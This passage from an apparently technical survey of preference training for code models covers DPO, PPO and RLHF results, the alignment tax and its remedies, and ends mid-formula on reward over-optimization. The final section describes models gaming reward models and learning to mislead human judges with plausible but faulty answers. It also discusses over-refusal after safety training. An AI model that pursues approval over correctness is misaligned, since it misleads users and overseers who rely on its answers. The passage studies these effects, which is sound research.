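The language models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better at spotting wrong programs. Comments in the code misled some of them. Two small models that Liu and colleagues trained as judges scored 63.0% and 59.5% on judging correctness when the comments were removed, but 59.1% and 53.3% when they were left in. A comment describes what the code should do, which can make a faulty program look right.

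The three developers also picked the program they would rather use from pairs written for 309 further tasks. Only 145 pairs had no conflicting choices. A model trained on one developer's preferences may therefore produce code that another would reject.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned starting points

Sivapiran and Uddin trained five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, starting from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of each. Each model learned from between 31,000 and 73,000 pairs of programs it had generated. They trained separate copies for correctness and for code quality, first with SFT on the chosen programs, then with DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling by combining SFT on the best of n answers with IPO on pairs of the best and worst answers.

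The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for the copies trained on correctness, and a quality rating out of 10 for the copies trained on quality. The rating is the average of the scores GPT-3.5 gave them for instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation.

| Model | Start | HumanEval: before | DPO | BoNBoN | Quality: before | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Pretrained | 37.2 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
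| | Instruction-tuned | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Pretrained | 72.0 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Pretrained | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.0 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Pretrained | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
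| | Instruction-tuned | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Pretrained | 46.3 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

Sivapiran and Uddin report their results as relative changes, which on functional tests range from +42% for Llama-3-8B to −40% for CodeLlama-7B. Llama-3-8B gained 15.8 points, of which 9.8 came from SFT on passing programs, before DPO began. After both stages, it still scored 8 points below Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the same training made that version worse.

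CodeLlama's 40% loss on HumanEval is a drop from five solved problems to three, out of 164. Meta had reported a score of 33.5% for this model, so the starting score of 3.0% probably reflects a problem with the format of its answers. On MBPP, DPO raised the model's score from 55.6% to 60.8%. CodeLlama also had the largest non-functional gain in the paper's summary, 75%, from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale.

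For instruction-tuned models, alignment improved 51% of functional results, with an average gain of 4.9%, and 53% of non-functional results, with an average gain of 10.6%, according to the paper. These gains are also relative, so a 4.9% gain on a score of 60% is about 3 percentage points.

The averages also exclude results that did not improve, at least for code quality. A generous calculation from the published ratings gives exactly 53% and 10.6%. It takes the best of the SFT, DPO and BoNBoN versions for each rating, counts the overall average as a sixth rating, and averages only the 16 of 30 results that improved. With DPO alone, the mean quality rating of the five instruction-tuned models rose by about 0.18 points out of 10, and all of that rise came from Llama. The functional figures may have been calculated in a similar way. Elsewhere, the paper counts 15.8% of functional results from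 instruction-tuned models as net improvements, 36.8% as flat and 47.4% as worse.

GPT-3.5's quality ratings are rough. When the researchers rated 200 problems by hand, its ratings were within three points of theirs for 85% of the problems, and three points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale.

Sivapiran and Uddin defend using relative gains with a survey of 30 practitioners. Nearly half preferred a 40% relative improvement that ended at 80% overall to a 5% improvement that ended at 85%. But in the question, the 40% gain was in security, compliance and readability, while the 5% gain was in standard code quality, so the answers may have had little to do with relative gains.

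### SFT, DPO or both

Yin and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built the training pairs from 4,500 APPS problems and tested the models on another 500. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The correctness row is pass@5, and the security row is the share of secure programs on a separate test. The other rows give the share of programs that met the quality standard among those that passed all their tests.

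| Preference | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Secure | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Free of code smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficient | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Simple | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Concise | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

SFT produced most of the improvement in every row. Adding DPO afterwards didn't raise the correctness score of any of the six models, but it gave all six their highest share of concise programs. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to whether anyone can verify that a solution is the best possible. Imitating a program that passes every test is enough for correctness, because such a program can't become more correct. But the fastest known program may not be the fastest possible, so DPO could lead the model to a faster one.

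The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The 1.2-point difference in correctness between SFT and the combined training amounts to only six problems, which is well within the noise. The shares in the last three rows also exclude failing programs. Qwen solved 22.8% of problems with a simple and correct program after SFT, but only 20.4% after the combined training. DPO made the passing programs slightly simpler and reduced the number of problems solved.

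The researchers also tracked the probabilities of 500 preferred and rejected programs, and of similar programs, during training. DPO made all of them less likely, including the preferred ones, even when it followed SFT. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Many of the programs in the pairs came from people or from much larger models, which may have made the problem worse.

Their own method, adaptive preference optimization, mixes the two losses:

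loss = α · DPO loss + (1 − α) · SFT loss

Here α is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. If α is 0.4, SFT gets 60% of the weight, and the weight shifts toward DPO as the model becomes more confident. The method never beat SFT on correctness and did worse for four models, but it raised Qwen's share of efficient programs to 90.8%. Training on the correctness pairs took 219 minutes, compared with 122 for SFT and 344 for SFT followed by DPO.

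### PPO and DPO on programming contests

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used test results directly as the reward for PPO, an early form of RLVR. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterated DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. Ordinary DPO used the correct and incorrect programs that come with CodeContests, a harder set of contest problems.

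The APPS columns below give pass@5. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem. These were tested on the examples in the problem statement, and ten were submitted.

| Training of Code Llama 34B | APPS: introductory | APPS: interview | APPS: competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | | | | 0.0% |
| SFT, then iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
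| SFT, then PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO more than doubled the score on competition problems. On CodeContests, it beat AlphaCode, a larger model from DeepMind that scored 16.4%. On introductory problems, PPO's effect varied with model size, raising the 13B model's score from 33.7% to 36.4% but lowering the 7B model's from 30.0% to 29.4%. Iterated DPO scored below SFT at all three sizes.

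After ordinary DPO, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code and solved no problems. Iterated DPO should have suffered less from displacement, since it used the model's own programs. But when the model failed all five attempts at an APPS problem, as it often did, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. Similar pairs, which paired a standard solution with the model's own mistake, also barely improved Yan and colleagues' models in mathematics.

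PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. With batches of 64, it cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterated DPO. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

DPO's score of zero is an extreme result. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, DPO without prior SFT improved correctness for five of the six models. In both studies, DPO after SFT did not make programs more correct. PPO also did better than DPO on coding in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

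### Rewards that go beyond existing tests

Running tests is slow, and an all-or-nothing reward gives no credit to a nearly correct program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward from static checking, which examines a program without running it, improved three of the models and cut training time by up to half for some. A static check can find undefined variables or broken syntax, but it would accept the faulty leap-year function.

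Many programming problems lack good tests. *ACECODER* (2025) has language models write tests and filter out unreliable ones, then uses the test results to form pairs of programs and train reward models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The quality of such tests limits what a code model can learn. In *ATGen* (2025), a code model kept improving when its tests came from a generator trained to write them, but its reward for passing tests from weaker generators stopped rising.

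Reward models can also judge qualities that tests don't cover. *ReCode* (2025) trains one on preference pairs to score the reasoning a model writes while producing a program. Liu and colleagues trained small judge models on code from before and after programmers' edits, and on weak programs paired with a larger model's corrections. This training raised one 12B model's accuracy at judging correctness from 51.4% to 58.8%. Three developers reached 84.9%, so a judge like this would be a poor substitute for tests.

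### Votes by working programmers

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers at work, rather than in a study where they know that they are judging code. Its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor shows two completions from different models, and the user accepts one with a keystroke or keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions.

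The median vote took seven seconds, compared with nearly eight minutes per judgement in Liu and colleagues' study. That is rarely long enough to verify a program, but it may be long enough to see whether a completion matches what the programmer was about to write, which no standard test measures.

The ranking of ten models by users' votes was very different from their rankings on three coding benchmarks. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena was 0.62. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that benchmark rankings differ from users' preferences. But algorithm problems of the type in most benchmarks made up only 18% of the users' work, and Chi and colleagues found that models'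 win rates depended much more on the type of task than on the programming language.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let people run both programs before voting, which matters most for games and web pages. They then asked 15 language models to predict 4,731 of the votes, with a tie as a third option. Seeing the output, such as a screenshot, made 13 of the models more accurate. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, though InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The voters had seen the programs run, so a model that sees the output should agree with them more often. Higher agreement doesn't show that either the voters or the models picked the correct program, and people can be persuaded to approve programs that fail.

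### Training on accepted suggestions

Code editors produce preference data as people use them, because every suggestion is either accepted or rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, an AI code editor company, uses this data to train Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of the model throughout the day and trains on users' reactions to them, so the data stays on-policy. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that each cycle of release and training takes one and a half to two hours.

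The training uses single suggestions instead of pairs, and the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose the developer wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. A reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence achieves this. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

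0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%.

The code suggestion model that Cursor released in September 2025 makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The model mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes it less distracting, but the figures don't show that its code became more correct.

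*Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news report, describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, another of its models, in March 2026, producing a new version about every five hours. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning to train the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions.

Accepting a suggestion is a quick judgement, and a programmer may delete the code a minute later. Chi and colleagues propose measuring how long accepted code remains in place. This would allow time for bugs to appear, although code can also remain because nobody has looked at it again.

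## Loss of earlier abilities and ways to limit it

Preference training can make a model worse at things it could already do, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not harm large models. The two best-known measurements of RLHF, published a year later, gave conflicting results.

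### What InstructGPT lost

Labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, yet InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues ran most of these tests with both zero-shot prompts, which contain only the instruction and the question, and few-shot prompts, which also contain worked examples. For DROP, these examples were four more passages with questions and answers. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

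| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
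| | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The few-shot DROP scores suggest that most of the loss came from preference training rather than SFT. With worked examples, the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could still do the task, while the PPO model scored 7.5 points lower than GPT-3. In the zero-shot scores, however, most of the drop appeared after SFT, before any preference training. On SQuAD and translation, PPO scored far below SFT with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

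The difference between the SFT and PPO columns only approximates the effect of PPO, because PPO started from a different SFT model. The SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations, while PPO's starting model was trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The scoring rule helps explain the SFT model's low zero-shot score on DROP. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. For example, one question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that gives only those words scores 1. The reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is just as correct, but it scores 0.46 under simple word matching that ignores "the". SFT on full replies to customers probably taught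 the model to write longer answers like this one, and the worked examples showed it that short answers were expected.

Some scores improved. On RTE, where the model judges whether a passage implies a statement, the few-shot score rose from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 71.1% after PPO. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% to 75.2%.

### Anthropic's larger models

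In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on people's judgements of which reply was more helpful or more harmful. On seven tests, including MMLU, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved with zero-shot prompts and stayed level with few-shot prompts. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only test on which these large models did not improve.

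This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to respond well to a question on its own, and that worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. The results on code also suggest this. RLHF raised a 52-billion-parameter code model's pass@k score on HumanEval for every k from 1 to 100, although the preference data contained almost no code. But the gain was modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

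Model size can't explain why the two studies disagree, since the largest InstructGPT had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice or needed only a word or a short phrase, while InstructGPT's scores fell most on written answers and translations. However, the studies also disagree on HellaSwag, which both used. PPO without pretraining text lowered OpenAI's zero-shot score by 3.8 points, while Anthropic's large models improved.

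### Forgotten or suppressed

A language model uses the same parameters for every task. An update that makes a polite refusal more likely also slightly changes which words the model would choose in a translation. Over thousands of updates, these changes can add up and damage the model's underlying ability to translate if the preference data contains no translations to correct them.

In other cases the model keeps the ability but its answers don't show it. It may answer in a form that scores poorly on the test, as on DROP, or it may refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on harmlessness judgements did much worse than chance at predicting which replies people found helpful, so a policy trained on such a reward would learn to be evasive. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that safety training had made its R1 model refuse some factual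 questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese version of the factual test SimpleQA, and DeepSeek said it could have scored over 70% without the safety training.

A prompt alone can suppress a model's knowledge. In tests of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to the TruthfulQA prompt telling the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The PPO model's share of true answers rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. Both runs used the same parameters, so forgetting can't explain the drop.

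Researchers can look for surviving knowledge in several ways. They can add worked examples to the prompt, compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers instead of reading its text, or sample many answers and check whether any is right. They can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples of an old task. If performance recovers on the whole task, the model had probably kept most of what it needed.

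These checks can show that a model kept an ability, but they can't show that it lost one, because a better prompt might still restore performance. After PPO, InstructGPT's translation score stayed 13 points below GPT-3's even with worked examples. That makes a real loss of ability more likely, but a strong new behavior learned in training could also outweigh a few examples.

### Counting forgotten questions one by one

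Average scores can hide forgetting. If a model forgets 50 facts and learns to answer 50 other questions, its score stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards. They also subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

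adjusted forgetting = F − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

Here F is the share of questions that changed from right to wrong, a is the accuracy before or after training, and k is the number of options per question.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 120 changed from wrong to right. A model that guesses is wrong three times out of four, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 correct guesses. About 30% of those, or 30 questions, would turn wrong by chance. That leaves about 90 forgotten questions, or 9%, even though the average score did not change.

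The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. A model that half knows an answer would get it right on some runs and wrong on others, even with no training between them, because its answers are partly random. The correction does not fully remove these changes, so it probably overstates forgetting. Harmon and colleagues also point out that their measure can't separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use.

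Researchers compared nearly 30 models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning, which in most of these models included preference training, caused low to moderate forgetting. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics questions changed from wrong to right. Larger models forgot less. The researchers had expected much more forgetting, based on earlier research on training models on one task after another.

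### What DPO costs an instruction-tuned model

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the alignment tax on two newer models that their developers had already aligned. They trained each model with DPO for three passes over about 42,500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: before | After DPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: before | After DPO |
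|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 65.7 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.6 | 79.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 61.0 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.6 | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 | 80.0 |

Llama's GSM8K score fell by 8.3 points, far more than sampling noise would explain. Its HumanEval score fell by nine problems, so that loss is less certain. Qwen lost much less overall, and the study doesn't establish why.

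The dataset may have made the losses larger. The answers in HH-RLHF come mostly from the models that Bai and colleagues built in 2022, so they are unlike anything these newer models would write, and such off-policy pairs make likelihood displacement more likely. Ivison and colleagues also saw small losses in reasoning and coding after DPO on HH-RLHF, but gains in both after DPO on UltraFeedback. The table therefore shows the effect of one old dataset on a good model, and a developer with fresh pairs might see much smaller losses.

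### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training models to reason at length made them less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning. The study used two safety datasets, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. Some of this training was plain fine-tuning on example answers, so the trade-off isn't specific to preference methods.

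Later research has looked for ways to make these models safe with less loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including training on shorter safety reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about whether a request is safe, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally runs reinforcement learning with several automatically checked rewards. The 2025 survey concluded that the remedies available at the time reduced the loss, but that a slight loss remained.

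More recent evidence suggests that reasoning can also weaken safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers to harmful requests at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The increase for the largest model, from 18.3% to 20.0%, was too small to rule out chance. Each comparison used the same parameters with reasoning on and off, so this weakening can occur without further training.

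Preference training can also erode safety learned in earlier stages. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and SFT cut this to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it down to 3.9%. On AILuminate, another safety test, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training, even as the model became more capable.

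### The last general stage in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B went through a late stage of reinforcement learning that covered general tasks as well as reasoning. In 2025, their developers published scores from before and after this stage. The table gives Qwen3's scores with reasoning turned on.

| | R1: before | R1: after | Qwen3-32B: before | Qwen3-32B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
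| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 71.2 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 78.1 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (AI judge) | 75.6 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

Both models improved on the AI-judged chat test and at following instructions, while their mathematics and code scores changed much less. R1 gained slightly in those two subjects and Qwen3 lost slightly. Qwen3 had already lost 1.9 points on AIME and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench in the previous stage, when it was trained with SFT to answer both with and without reasoning. Its developers suggested that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened its specialized abilities, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

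R1 may have avoided a loss because DeepSeek kept mathematics and coding problems with checked answers in the final stage of training, and used preference rewards only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. A model that keeps training on old skills is less likely to lose them. But the two recipes differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

Amazon's Rufus-Air is a clearer test of RLHF's effect because RLHF was a separate final stage. That stage left the AIME 2025 score unchanged, so training on preferences does not necessarily cause the damage that Kim and colleagues measured.

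### Pretraining text and a stronger KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues reduced InstructGPT's losses by continuing to train on ordinary text during PPO. They added a term to the objective:

J(π) + γ · E[log π(pretraining text)]

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" adds a term to the PPO objective that rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. It sets the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and uses eight pretraining examples for every answer in the PPO training, which doubled the training time.

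The last column of the InstructGPT table shows the remedy's effect. With worked examples, the SQuAD score returned to GPT-3's level, the HellaSwag score rose above it, and the DROP and translation scores recovered most of what they had lost under PPO. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before. The zero-shot DROP score hardly moved, as one would expect if that loss came from the form of the answers. The remedy also lowered the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 75.2% to 68.9%.

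A stronger KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β from 0.02 up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Performance on DROP and SQuAD still didn't recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that pretraining text covers far more of what a model can do, while the penalty is measured only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. The model can stay close to the reference model on those answers and still drift on French sentences that never appear in training.

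### Averaging weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a remedy that needs no extra training. They took the model from before RLHF, with parameters θ₀, and the model from after it, with parameters θ, and mixed them:

θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.58 after it, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.54. Setting α to 0 restores the old model, and setting it to 1 keeps the new one.

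Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B. After SFT, they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while commonsense question answering first improved and then declined. Stopping earlier would therefore have prevented some of the loss, but the reward would have been lower.

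All the remedies tested gave up some reward to preserve earlier abilities. For a given reward, model averaging preserved more of these abilities than nearly all the others, including early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much of that text as RLHF data. However, the added text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

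The best value of α differs between layers. Averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and the earlier abilities, perhaps because those layers handle basic features of words that every task needs. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that chooses a separate α for each group of layers, which also worked with DPO and on Mistral-7B.

Harmon and colleagues later found, however, that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting across the training pipelines they studied. Averaging two good models works only if the parameters halfway between them also make a good model. This is more plausible after a short round of RLHF than after long training on reasoning, because the longer training gives the parameters more time to move apart.

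### Choosing the pairs

Kim and colleagues kept DPO unchanged and removed the preference pairs most likely to do damage. Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair on three features and keeps the 5% with the lowest total risk, about 2,200 pairs. Scoring takes at most one pass of the starting model over the data.

The reference margin compares how likely the model finds the two answers before training:

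reference margin = log π_ref(y_w|x)/n_w − log π_ref(y_l|x)/n_l

With a large positive margin, the model already prefers the chosen answer, so it learns little from the pair. With a large negative margin, training has to reverse a strong existing preference, which requires large parameter changes. BALIGN avoids both kinds of pair. To test this approach, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by their risk of reducing earlier abilities and trained Llama on each group separately. General ability fell by 0.1 points with the lowest-risk group and by 3.5 points with the highest-risk group.

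The second feature is the difference in length between the two answers in a pair. Small changes per token add up over a long answer, so when one answer is much longer, the DPO margin can grow even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. When the pairs were sorted by length difference, the loss was 0.4 points for the lowest-risk group and 2.2 points for the highest.

The third feature is how many distinctive words a pair shares with general benchmark questions. This overlap had little effect on forgetting, but the model learned the preferences better when trained on the pairs with the least overlap.

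The table compares BALIGN's selection with all the pairs and with a random 5% of them. The gain is the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

| Model and data | Ability lost: all | Random 5% | BALIGN | Preference gain: all | Random 5% | BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
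| Llama, harmlessness | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 8.4 |

Much of the benefit comes from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided between half and four-fifths of the loss. Training on the selected pairs avoided more, and the preference gains, which were slightly higher than with all the pairs, are better evidence for selection. But these gains were measured by comparing the probabilities of existing answers, so they don't show that the models wrote better or safer answers.

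### Projecting gradients

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general examples, such as questions that test truthfulness. They change the direction of each safety update by removing the part that lies along those gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the safety loss is (−3, 4) while the gradient of a general loss is (2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step changes the parameters by (0.03, −0.04). To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 0.25 and raises the general loss by 0.06. The projection removes the movement along the first parameter and leaves (0, −0.04). The safety loss then falls by only 0.16, but the general loss doesn't change.

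The protection is approximate and holds only for small steps and for the abilities that the general examples cover. The gradients from those examples change as the model learns, so the software has to recompute them from time to time. Sun and colleagues also say that interfering gradients are only one cause of the tax. Removing the interference would not fix a badly chosen dataset or a model that has learned to refuse too often.

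They applied SFT and then DPO on safety data to two instruction-tuned models. With projection, the average gain over the starting model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety tests with tests of knowledge, instruction following and robustness, so the rise could come from better safety, less forgetting or both. None of the ten tests measures mathematics or coding.

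### Whether alignment can raise ability

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an online alignment research forum, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF. The essay argues that all the leading developers adopted RLHF, whatever they thought about safety, because it made their models better at tasks and conversation and they needed it to compete. It adds that GPT-4 is far more useful than its pretrained version.

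RLHF can make a model more useful without making it more able. It made GPT-4 much easier to use, but hardly changed its exam scores. When OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams in 2023, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Bai and colleagues' results fit this too, since a good prompt helped the original code model as much as RLHF did.

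Other results support the essay more strongly. DPO clearly raised Tülu 3's MATH score, starting from a model that SFT had already taught to answer questions. Training on checked answers has produced even larger gains. Whether such training counts as alignment depends partly on the definition, because it rewards correct answers and does not address harm.

One reader of the essay objected that the gains come from rewarding helpfulness and that rewarding harmlessness reduces them. The reader expected models to become even more capable if labelers judged only helpfulness. Kim and colleagues' experiments partly test this, because they trained separate models on helpfulness pairs alone. With their dataset, training for helpfulness reduced ability as much as training for harmlessness did. Llama's average fell to 71.5, almost exactly as far as with harmlessness pairs, and Qwen's fell to 79.2, compared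 with 80.0 with harmlessness pairs.

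## Answers that win approval without being correct

Classic RLHF rewards answers that score well, which are not always the good answers developers want. The scores can be wrong because labelers often judge an answer in a few minutes with no means of checking it, and because the reward model predicts their judgements imperfectly.

Suppose a program with a tidy layout and confident comments works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one. A labeler who tries two ordinary lists approves it. The reward model can't run code, but it has learned that labelers tend to approve programs that look like this, so it also scores the program highly. Fixing the crash wouldn't raise the score, so training doesn't push the model toward fixing it.

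If the policy exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, a developer who reads a few of its answers will see that they are bad. Exploitation of a mistake that people also make is harder to notice, because the answers look good to the developer too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, consider the second case more dangerous for this reason.

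### Over-optimization curves

Reward over-optimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where real quality stops improving or starts to fall. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, which they called the gold reward model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and tracked the policy's scores from both the smaller model and the gold model.

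The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

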